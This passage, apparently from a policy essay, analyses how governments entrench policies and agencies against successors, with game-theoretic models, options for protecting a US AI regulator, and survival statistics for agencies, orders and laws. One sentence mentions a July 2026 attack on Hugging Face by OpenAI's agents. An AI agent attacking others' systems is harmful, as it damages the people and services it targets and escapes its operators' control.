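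A hypothetical example shows when a party gains by insulating a policy from its successors. Suppose a testing policy is worth 10 a term to the party that made it when that party governs, and 0 when its rivals govern, because they switch it off. If the party insulates the policy, the tests work less well but survive every election, and the policy is worth 7 in every term. Without insulation, a party with probability p of governing in a future term expects 10p from the policy in that term, so it gains by insulating when p is below 70%. At 50%, insulation replaces an expected 5 with a certain 7, while at 90% it replaces an expected 9 with the same 7.

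The 70% figure applies only to future terms. The party is governing now, so it gives up 3 in the present term by insulating. If it looks n terms ahead and values them all equally, it gains from insulating only when p is below 0.7 − 0.3/n. The cut-off is 60% for a party that looks three terms ahead and 40% for one that looks only one term ahead, so short-sighted politicians will insulate less often.

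De Figueiredo uses a similar trade-off to correct Moe. In his model, electoral weakness explains insulation better than uncertainty does. Suppose one party governs 80% of the time and its rival 20%, and a policy worth 10 at full value is worth 7 once insulated. Looking only at future terms, the weak party expects 2 without insulation, so it insulates, while the strong party expects 8 and does not. If the insulated policy were worth 9, both would insulate, and if it were worth 1, neither would. Evenly matched parties both expect 5, so they make the same choice whatever the insulated policy is worth. The later journal version, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), concludes that the conditions for insulation are rare.

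The model assumes that whoever governs can insulate a policy, but the politicians with the most reason to protect one often lack the votes. President Biden could not insulate his AI order because his party had lost the House almost ten months before he signed it.

### Leaving each other's policies alone

Parties can also protect their policies through an unspoken truce. In de Figueiredo's simpler game, one of two parties governs each term, runs its own programme and decides whether to scrap its rival's. A party's payoff is 1 if only its own programme is running, 0 if only its rival's is, and β if both are. Each party leaves the other's programme alone until the other breaks the truce, and from then on scraps it whenever in office.

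Let γ be a party's chance of governing in any later term, and let δ be how much it values each term compared with the one before. Keeping the truce brings the party β each term, which adds up to β/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 1 now and an average of γ in each later term, which adds up to 1 + δγ/(1 − δ). The truce therefore holds if β is at least 1 − δ + δγ for both parties. With δ at 0.9 and evenly matched parties (γ = 0.5), sharing must be worth at least 0.55. A party that governs 80% of the time loses little from retaliation, so it keeps the truce only if sharing is worth at least 0.82.

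The theory that governments show restraint for fear of retaliation fits parliamentary systems such as Britain's, where a new majority can repeal whatever protections its predecessors wrote into law. Labour's decision to keep Sunak's AI institute is consistent with the theory, but Labour wanted the institute anyway, so the case does not show that fear of retaliation mattered.

De Figueiredo gives two historical cases, which illustrate his models more than they test them. When Congress created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927, broadcasters and listeners all wanted someone to stop stations from interfering with each other, and there was no sign of organised opposition. Congress gave the commission wide discretion and little instruction beyond serving the public interest. The second case is tariffs, on which the parties disagreed. Republicans controlled both houses in 18 of the 30 Congresses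 from 1871 to 1931, and Democrats in five. Because Republicans had little fear of losing power, they regularly undid the Democrats' tariff cuts. In 1934 Democrats tried to make their cuts last by moving control over tariffs from Congress to the president.

### Bargains, vetoes and people with a stake

An agency can undo a political bargain even without an election. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, show why lawmakers may then be unable to restore it. In an invented example, the law requires no review of new AI models. The House wants a 60-day review, the Senate 40 days and the president 10. They settle on 18 days, which all three prefer to no review. The agency then cuts its reviews to 12 days. Both houses want the original deal back, but the president prefers 12 days to 18 and vetoes the bill to restore it.

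Lawmakers who foresee this can build protection into the agency's procedures. McCubbins and colleagues expect procedures to recreate the political pressures of the original bargain by giving the groups that took part in it a say in later decisions. They also expect lawmakers to "stack the deck" for favoured groups. If those groups later change their minds, the agency's policy should change too, without a new statute. Slow procedures also help, because supporters learn of a change before the agency has made it.

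One of the strongest procedural tools is the burden of proof. A drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, but when McCubbins and colleagues wrote, officials had to show that a chemical was dangerous before they could stop its sale. If AI developers must prove a model safe and wait for approval, a regulator that does nothing blocks every release, so the industry will press a hostile president to keep the office staffed. If officials must instead prove danger, an inactive regulator lets every model through. The missed-deadline provision in the American AI Security Act would have much the same effect.

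The evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines public comments on a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. The agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. An AI regulator might well do the same, since few commenters would have as much money at stake as a frontier developer facing a delay.

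George Tsebelis's theory of veto players, set out in a 1995 article and a 2002 book, explains why laws last. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the law. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their aims move further apart, and as the members of each body agree more among themselves. Simply counting veto players can mislead, because a second chamber with exactly the same aims as the first adds no obstacle.

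Starting in January 2027, divided government will make existing federal AI law harder to change, so its gaps will also be harder to close. Veto players do not stop a president from neglecting a law, because he can bring fewer cases without anyone's agreement.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik argues that reforms passed by the US Congress last when they break up the interests behind the old policy and lead people to invest in the new one. After Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, existing airlines reorganised their routes and new ones entered the market, and few of them wanted the old controls back. The 1986 tax reform removed many tax breaks but gave few groups a strong interest in keeping them out, and later Congresses added new breaks. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) discusses a related theory, in which social movements win a major statute and the agencies that carry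 it out help to entrench it.

An AI regulator could gain similar supporters, such as insurers that set prices using its test results or hospitals that depend on its warnings about software flaws. But safety testing mainly benefits people who avoid a disaster, and they may never learn that it helped them. Investors in data centres know what they would lose if the government revoked a permit, which helps explain why Congress protected permits before it protected CAISI.

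### Protecting an AI regulator

If Congress created a federal regulator that had to examine frontier models and could block dangerous releases, its sponsors would want it to survive a president who disliked it. They would have several ways to protect it, but none would be reliable on its own.

A government that wants to bind its successors usually starts with a statute, which a president cannot repeal alone. Courts can enforce detailed duties more easily than general ones, so its sponsors might require an examination of every covered model within 60 days. But an agency director who opposes the law could meet every deadline with tests that all models pass. Standard tests have a further weakness if Peterson is right that insiders learn from stable criteria what will get through.

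A board of five members with staggered terms and seats for both parties would change course more slowly than a single director, and dissenting members could tell the public what the board was doing. A president can get around this by leaving seats empty until too few members remain to vote. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, could not decide cases for this reason from January 2017 to March 2022. Protecting members from removal used to make boards stronger, but *Trump v. Slaughter* probably rules that out for a federal regulator that can block a model. The ruling does not stop California or New York from protecting their own officials.

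Outgoing officials can also pass authority down to career staff. Feinstein and Nou find in *Strategic Subdelegation* that political appointees are more willing to do this when civil servants share their views, particularly in the last months before the other party takes over. For example, the departing director of an AI regulator could let its scientists decide which models need more tests. Her successor could take that authority back, but might have to explain why.

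Independent funding would protect an AI regulator from annual budget votes, but not from a director who refuses to spend. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, and in February 2025 its new acting head said it needed none for the next quarter. An AI regulator could instead charge developers a fee for each examination, but with so few frontier developers, it would depend heavily on the companies it oversees.

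An expiry date mostly weakens a policy, because a successor who dislikes it only has to wait. The Defense Production Act lapsed twice in late 2025, although few people wanted to abolish it. Expiry dates are more useful for details that will go out of date, such as a computing threshold. Congress could make the regulator permanent but require a new threshold every three years. The old threshold would have to stay in force until the new one is ready, or a hostile director could free every developer from the law by missing a deadline.

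Private auditors can keep working when officials lose interest, and they would have a financial reason to defend laws that require audits. Illinois's audit law will rely on them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment* recommends adding outside assessment and published criteria for trusted partners to the federal order of 2 June 2026. But developers usually choose and pay their auditors, so auditors would not necessarily have a stake in making audits strict.

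A treaty would give foreign governments a reason to object if a successor dropped the policy. The United States and China might agree, for example, to let inspectors check the largest training runs. If an American president withdrew, China could stop complying too, which might deter a president worried about Chinese models. A treaty would do much less to protect the regulator's domestic work, unless the other country cared whether American officials did it properly and could check.

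### When the executive stops working

The last method is to spread duties over several bodies, so that no single official can stop all of them. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* compares good AI policy to a well-designed aircraft, which can still land after an engine fails. The essay argues that AI policy should keep working when the president and his departments do not, because its supporters will not always be in power.

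The essay's main example is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill. It would protect employees who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to specific dangers from AI, even if no one has broken the law. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could sue in federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. A hostile department could still reject the complaint hastily, as the essay concedes, but it would have to put its decision on record. The larger gap is that the bill would not require anyone to act on what employees report.

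Asterisk also recommends giving Congress its own technical experts, as it had in the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, and argues that capacity created by statute is more likely to last. The office's history only partly supports this. It outlasted five changes of president, but the Republican Congress elected in 1994 stopped funding it. Placing experts in Congress therefore protects them from the president but not from a new congressional majority.

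A third proposal is a network of technical experts, based at the FTC and protected by statute, who would help state attorneys general. The essay predates the ruling that lets presidents dismiss FTC commissioners, since RealClearBooks' *AI Policy Must Fail Gracefully* (2026) carried an extract on 13 May 2026. The FTC now looks like a poor place for experts meant to keep working under a hostile president. A university or an association of states might be safer, though Congress or the president could still cut off any federal money.

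According to the essay, spreading authority can slow down a good administration as well as a bad one. It can also leave each body too small to do the work. Fifty attorneys general with two engineers each would have a hundred engineers in total, but perhaps none who could run a serious test for biological weapons. Duplicating powers to investigate and sue therefore makes more sense than duplicating the testing laboratory.

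### The objection from democracy

Entrenchment makes elections matter less. If voters elect a president who promised to abolish AI testing, but he can't, they have some reason to doubt that their votes mattered.

American law forbids the most direct kind of entrenchment. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, describe the constitutional principle that "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". Congress therefore could not pass an AI law by simple majority and require a two-thirds vote to repeal it. Posner and Vermeule think courts should abandon this principle. They argue that legislatures already bind their successors in many accepted ways, such as long contracts, and that a legislature may do more good if others can rely on its promises. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a blog post about a dispute over the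 Senate's rules, notes that they defend entrenchment even for statutes.

Posner and Vermeule's argument is somewhat persuasive for AI, since a company might spend more on secure facilities if it knew that the security rules would last. But in de Figueiredo's model, the groups most eager to insulate a policy are those that expect to lose elections. Under Posner and Vermeule's approach, a party with one brief majority could control AI policy for decades.

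*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) defines entrenchment broadly, as the ways in which incumbents protect themselves and their favoured policies from normal democratic change. This includes formal rules against repeal, but also "functional" entrenchment, in which a government changes political conditions so that repeal becomes unlikely, for example by shifting decisions to courts, agencies or international bodies. A large auditing industry with good lobbyists could protect an AI law as effectively as a two-thirds vote requirement for repeal would. Courts police formal entrenchment far more than functional entrenchment, and Levinson and Sachs doubt that this difference is easy to justify.

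One reply is that functional entrenchment still lets a determined majority win. Congress could abolish compulsory audits by an ordinary vote, even if auditors objected. A better reply, for AI in particular, is that a government that declines to regulate can also bind its successors. If it lets a company publish the weights of a dangerous model, no later government can recall them, even if voters elected that government to impose stricter rules.

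The democratic objection is also weaker against laws that guarantee tests and published results than against laws that fix which models companies may sell, so the case for entrenching testing and publication is much stronger than the case for entrenching bans. Under a testing and publication law, a new president can still allow a release, but he must do so knowing the risk, and voters can judge him for it, whereas a ban takes the decision away from him.

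### The objection from error

Lawmakers may also entrench a mistake. For example, if Congress had written Biden's computing threshold into law in 2023, a regulator would now need a new law to cover dangerous models trained with less computing power.

Entrenched procedures can also favour whoever was present when lawmakers wrote them. McCubbins and colleagues describe air-pollution policy as partly a contest between existing factories and new ones. Today's large AI developers could similarly support expensive safety procedures that they can afford and future competitors can't. If those procedures also gave the large developers a formal say in later rules, their advantage would be hard to remove.

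Procedures also slow down useful action. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, has published the complaint that court challenges, rigid rulemaking and environmental reviews frustrate government action that progressives want. A regulator that needed a year of notice and comment to weaken its tests would probably also need a year to strengthen them, even after an incident such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

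The usual answer is to entrench the regulator and its basic powers but leave thresholds and test methods flexible. This helps, but hostile officials can use the same flexibility to weaken the rules. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by making rules harder to loosen than to tighten. For example, the regulator could add a test immediately but would have to publish evidence and wait six months before dropping one. This favours caution, so it would be a bad choice if too much caution turned out to do more harm than too little.

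The EU's delegated acts instead let the Commission update the AI Act's computing threshold, while elected politicians in the Parliament or Council can block the change. This offers less protection if all three institutions want to weaken the rule, but anyone who tried to stop them would then face the objection from democracy.

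## Statistical studies of how long orders, agencies and laws last

Political scientists have tested theories of entrenchment on large numbers of American orders, agencies, programmes and laws, and on smaller sets of cases elsewhere. If parties try to destroy what their rivals built, agencies should close more often after the party in power changes. If protective design works, agencies founded by statute should last longer than those that a president set up alone.

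### How survival analysis works

Most of this research uses survival analysis, which estimates how long things last and what makes them end sooner. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live with an illness, and LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* explains how the same method works for laws. The central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance that something ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

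Survival analysis can also handle cases that haven't ended yet. Suppose an agency opened in 1990 and was still running when a study ended in 1997. Survival analysis records that the agency lasted at least seven years and leaves its end date open. Excluding it, or treating 1997 as the year it closed, would make agencies look shorter-lived than they are.

Suppose, using invented rates, that a testing institute faces a 3% risk of abolition each year. Its chance of lasting eight years, or two presidential terms, is 0.97⁸, or 78%. If another party takes office and the risk rises to 10% for one of those years, the chance falls to 0.97⁷ × 0.90, or 73%. The ordinary 3% risk lowers the institute's chance of survival by 22 percentage points over eight years, while the year of higher risk lowers it by a further five to six.

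### How often agencies close

Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, examined more than 400 units of US executive departments and concluded that agencies mostly survive. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reports that only 27 of the 421 agencies in Kaufman's data had ended. But Kaufman used only the agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed many short-lived agencies that opened and closed between those years.

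Lewis instead used the government's official directory to list 426 agencies that opened between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had closed. His article gives this as 62%, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* correctly gives 59%.

The agencies in Lewis's main model existed for a combined 6,477 years, so the 251 closures work out at about 3.9% a year. At that rate, an agency has a 73% chance of lasting eight years but only a 14% chance of lasting fifty. This removes some of the conflict with Kaufman, because an agency can be fairly likely to survive any one presidency and still be unlikely to outlive its founders.

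Lewis also found that an agency was about 67% more likely to close in a year when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was founded. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because the agency's defenders were then less likely to control either branch. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to close as those based on executive action.

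The risk was highest after a complete reversal, when one party had controlled the government at an agency's founding and the other controlled it later. Lewis puts the increase at 236%. His model may imply a higher figure, since he seems to have added the separate effects, which multiply in this kind of model. Multiplying the estimates in his table gives a risk almost five times as high.

His averages allow a rougher version of the earlier calculation. About 46% of the years in his data were under a president from the other party, so the average risk of 3.9% splits into about 3.0% under a president from the same party and 4.9% under one from the other. Agencies with a founding statute accounted for about half of the years, which gives a risk of about 2.6% for those agencies and 5.2% for the rest.

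| Case | Yearly risk of closing | Chance of lasting eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, steady risk | 3% | 78% |
| Illustrative, one bad year | 3%, then 10% for one year | 73% |
| Average agency in Lewis's data | 3.9% | 73% |
| Four years under a friendly president, four under an unfriendly one | 3.0%, then 4.9% | 72% |
| Agency founded by statute | 2.6% | 81% |
| Agency founded by executive action | 5.2% | 65% |

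These splits ignore the other factors in his model, so they give only a sense of scale. Over eight years, the survival rate is about 16 percentage points higher for agencies founded by statute, whereas a full term under an unfriendly president lowers it by about six. Some of the 16-point difference may come from the kind of agency that Congress chooses to create by law.

### Age and protection

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises, and then falls. The standard view had long been that agencies get safer as they age because they collect allies. Politicians, they argued, hear about most agencies only when something goes wrong, and they wait until they have seen several failures because closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse. The risk should therefore rise as the bad news accumulates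 and fall once the worst agencies have gone.

They tested this on a cleaned version of Lewis's data, with 398 agencies, of which 227 (57%) closed. The risk did rise and then fall, but the timing of the peak is less clear. The year-by-year estimates put it in the second or fifth year, while the smoother models put it between the fifth and twelfth. The evidence for the early rise is also weaker than the evidence for the later fall. In the year-by-year estimates, the difference in risk between the first and fifth years only just passes a lenient test, which chance alone would pass about one time in ten.

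Budget deficits made closures less likely, which fits the idea that closing an agency costs money in the short run. A small testing institute may therefore be somewhat safer from closure when its government is looking for savings, although a minister can still cut its budget.

*The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) examines whether insulation from the president helps an agency survive. Carpenter and Lewis summarise his work as showing that some insulated agencies last longer. This supports Terry Moe's view that political winners can protect an agency against later opponents. But the data predate *Trump v. Slaughter*, so a new federal regulator could not count on the same benefit.

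Governments can also remove an agency's insulation from political control while keeping its work going. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which follows every Swedish executive agency from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganise to get rid of arrangements their predecessors imposed on them.

In Britain, the evidence on whether politics affects the survival of public bodies is mixed. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted heavy media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them. But O'Leary (2015) studied the coalition government's large 2010 reduction in public bodies and found no significant effect of political turnover. Advisory bodies were five times more likely than other types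 to be listed for abolition or merger.

The two results may be compatible. In a single cull, ministers review hundreds of bodies at once and may apply a simple rule, such as abolishing advisory committees. Over 23 years, ministers have many more occasions to drop a predecessor's project. This suggests that a new minister from the same party can also threaten UK AISI, and that good technical work may not protect it much.

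### Executive orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) applied survival analysis to executive orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. Thrower expected orders signed under unified government to be more likely to be revoked, because a president who doesn't have to compromise with Congress can write more partisan ones.

Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, repeated her analysis and extended it to 2021. They found that about 75% of all orders were never revoked by a later president. Revocations rose when the presidency changed party, but mainly for orders whose effects a successor could still change. Orders that immediately moved, released or reassigned government property or staff were about nine percentage points less likely to be revoked. A later president has less to gain from revoking such an order, because doing so can't put oil back in the ground or make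 published secrets secret again.

A single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounts for about 23% of all the revocations in the original data. It revoked more than 360 other orders, which his White House called obsolete or inactive. Leaving it out weakens Thrower's main effects, so part of what looks like political reversal may have been the routine removal of orders no longer in use.

By contrast, Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* used a simpler count and found that average yearly reversals were only slightly higher after a change of party (7.8) than without one (7.1). Its explanation is that most orders are routine. A plain average gives a minor staffing order the same weight as a president's main policy on AI, and it doesn't account for how many orders from the other party were available to revoke.

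For the same reason, the 75% survival rate is a poor guide to how long a prominent AI order will last. Biden's Order 14110, for example, lasted less than fifteen months. According to *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. New presidents have typically revoked a small number of orders, and those they campaigned against are obvious candidates.

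The next president will also inherit an unusually large number of executive orders. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026) counts 225 orders by Trump in 2025, against a yearly average of 38 under George W. Bush. A successor might revoke orders in bulk, and revocation rates from earlier presidencies would then underestimate the risk to current orders.

Lowande and Poznansky's finding suggests how a president could make an AI order's effects last longer. If an order directs a testing centre to publish its results, no successor can withdraw the published documents. An order requesting quarterly reports from developers leaves much less behind once the reports stop.

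### Programmes and statutes

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed all 2,059 federal programmes that the government set up between 1971 and 2003. Programmes are smaller and more numerous than agencies. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* reports that cuts, alterations and closures were common, and more so when control of Congress had switched parties. Closures also spiked in Reagan's first year.

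In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Eric Patashnik cited their work in putting the chance that a programme ends or changes substantially at 4–5% a year during its first ten years. At that rate, between 60% and 66% of programmes would last ten years without substantial change. The figure is close to Lewis's rate for agencies, but it also counts programmes that survived in a different form, which his mostly leaves out.

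Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied how long a significant law lasts before a later law strengthens or weakens it. They argue that this depends partly on conditions at enactment, including divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate. According to Lowande and Poznansky, they also argue that Congress is more likely to change complex laws, because the effects of those laws are uncertain in advance. A law on frontier models would almost certainly be complex.

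*The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (Ragusa 2010) uses data on landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 to study repeal. Good Authority notes that Ragusa counts a law as repealed when it loses at least one major provision. The risk of repeal rises for about five Congresses, or ten years, after a law passes and then falls steadily. If an AI statute passed in 2027 followed the same pattern, its risk of repeal would peak around 2037, after at least two more presidential elections.

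A later dataset covers major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Researchers found them by searching newspapers, reference books and other texts of the period (LSE, 2015). LegBranch reports that repeal was more likely after voters had removed the coalition that passed the law, and less likely when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. George Tsebelis's theory of veto players predicts the second result.

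*How long do policy changes matter* measures how long the effect of passing a law lasts by comparing referendum proposals that barely passed with ones that barely failed. Comparing all successful proposals with all failed ones would be misleading, because popular ideas are more likely both to pass and to survive. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the proposals that barely passed are in place, against just under 40% of those that barely failed, so winning a close vote raised a policy's chance of being in place by about 40 percentage points.

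This suggests that later majorities do not routinely undo what earlier ones did, though policies that reach a referendum may be simpler than a law on frontier models. Counting only whether a policy is still in force also misses amendments. Legislators could raise a testing law's computing threshold so high that it covered no model in use, and the law could still count as in force a century later.

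### Independence on paper and in practice

Research on central banks faces the same gap between legal text and practice, because some governments have kept their promise not to interfere with their central bank better than others. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries over four decades. They measured actual independence separately, using indicators including how often the governor changed and a questionnaire that specialists answered for 23 countries.

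If governors have long legal terms but keep leaving early, politicians are probably pushing them out. This turnover measure is also easy to apply to AI bodies. CAISSI lost two directors in 2026, which counts as high turnover.

Low turnover is harder to interpret, because a central bank governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may also keep the job for years. Similarly, an AI institute whose director has served for a decade might be independent, or it might never have published anything the government disliked.

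### Do these rates apply to AI bodies?

The agency datasets end long before the first AI testing institutes opened, so any forecast for those institutes depends on the choice of comparison group. Glor (2013) similarly argues that the survival of innovative public organisations is hard to interpret until researchers know the normal death rate for organisations of that kind.

CAISI looks vulnerable on Lewis's figures. It has no founding statute, and in 2025 and 2026 the president was not from the party that created it and his party controlled Congress. Lewis's estimates imply that this combination roughly triples the risk of termination. Divided government from January 2027 should lower that risk again.

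But the model would also classify the incoming Democratic House as unfriendly, because Republicans held the House when a Democratic administration founded the institute. That is probably wrong, since the centre's new critics in Congress mostly want it to publish more. Lewis uses party as a stand-in for opposition, which may be reasonably accurate across 426 agencies but can easily be wrong about a single agency.

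A lifetime average would understate the risk to the American and British institutes over the next few years. They turned three in November 2026, so they are at or approaching the age at which Carpenter and Lewis estimate agencies are most likely to be terminated. The institutes are also small, and Lewis left out offices too small for the government's directory, so his data can't show what happens to the smallest ones. Size may matter less than one would expect, though, because having a separate line in the federal budget made no clear difference in his model.

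Bad news may also affect AI bodies differently from other agencies. In Carpenter and Lewis's theory, politicians close agencies after visible failures. After an AI accident, they might blame the testing institute for missing a danger, or decide that they need it more. After the incidents of 2026, Burnham and the White House both asked for more testing and reporting. If that is the usual reaction, rapid progress in AI could protect these bodies in a way that has no close parallel in the older data.

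Until 1983, presidents could use reorganisation plans to close agencies that Congress had created, so Lewis's figures might overstate the risk of closure for a modern AI agency with its own statute.

The larger problem is how these studies define the end of an agency. Lewis reasonably doesn't count a change of name alone. For him, an agency that keeps part of its work ends only when its name, location and functions all change. CAISI would probably count as a survivor, despite its narrower mission. Lewis acknowledges that the death rate would be higher if he included agencies whose mission had changed beyond recognition. Carpenter and Lewis also leave out agencies that politicians severely underfunded but didn't abolish. They consider such cases rare and often a first step towards closure.

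The count can also err in the other direction, because an agency's work can continue after the agency ends. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Transportation Department. Greasley and Hanretty (2016) therefore distinguish the end of an agency from the end of its policy. If the White House absorbed CAISI's testing team and closed the centre, the statistics would count the centre as terminated even if the tests continued.

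As a second illustration, suppose an institute faces Lewis's 3.9% yearly risk of closing and a separate 5% yearly risk that a minister permanently redirects it to other work. After eight years, it has a 73% chance of still existing but a 48% chance (0.961⁸ × 0.95⁸) of still doing its original job. The 5% is invented because none of these agency studies measures the risk of redirection. To estimate that risk for AI institutes, researchers would need a yearly record of how many models each one tested, for which dangers, and whether it published the results.
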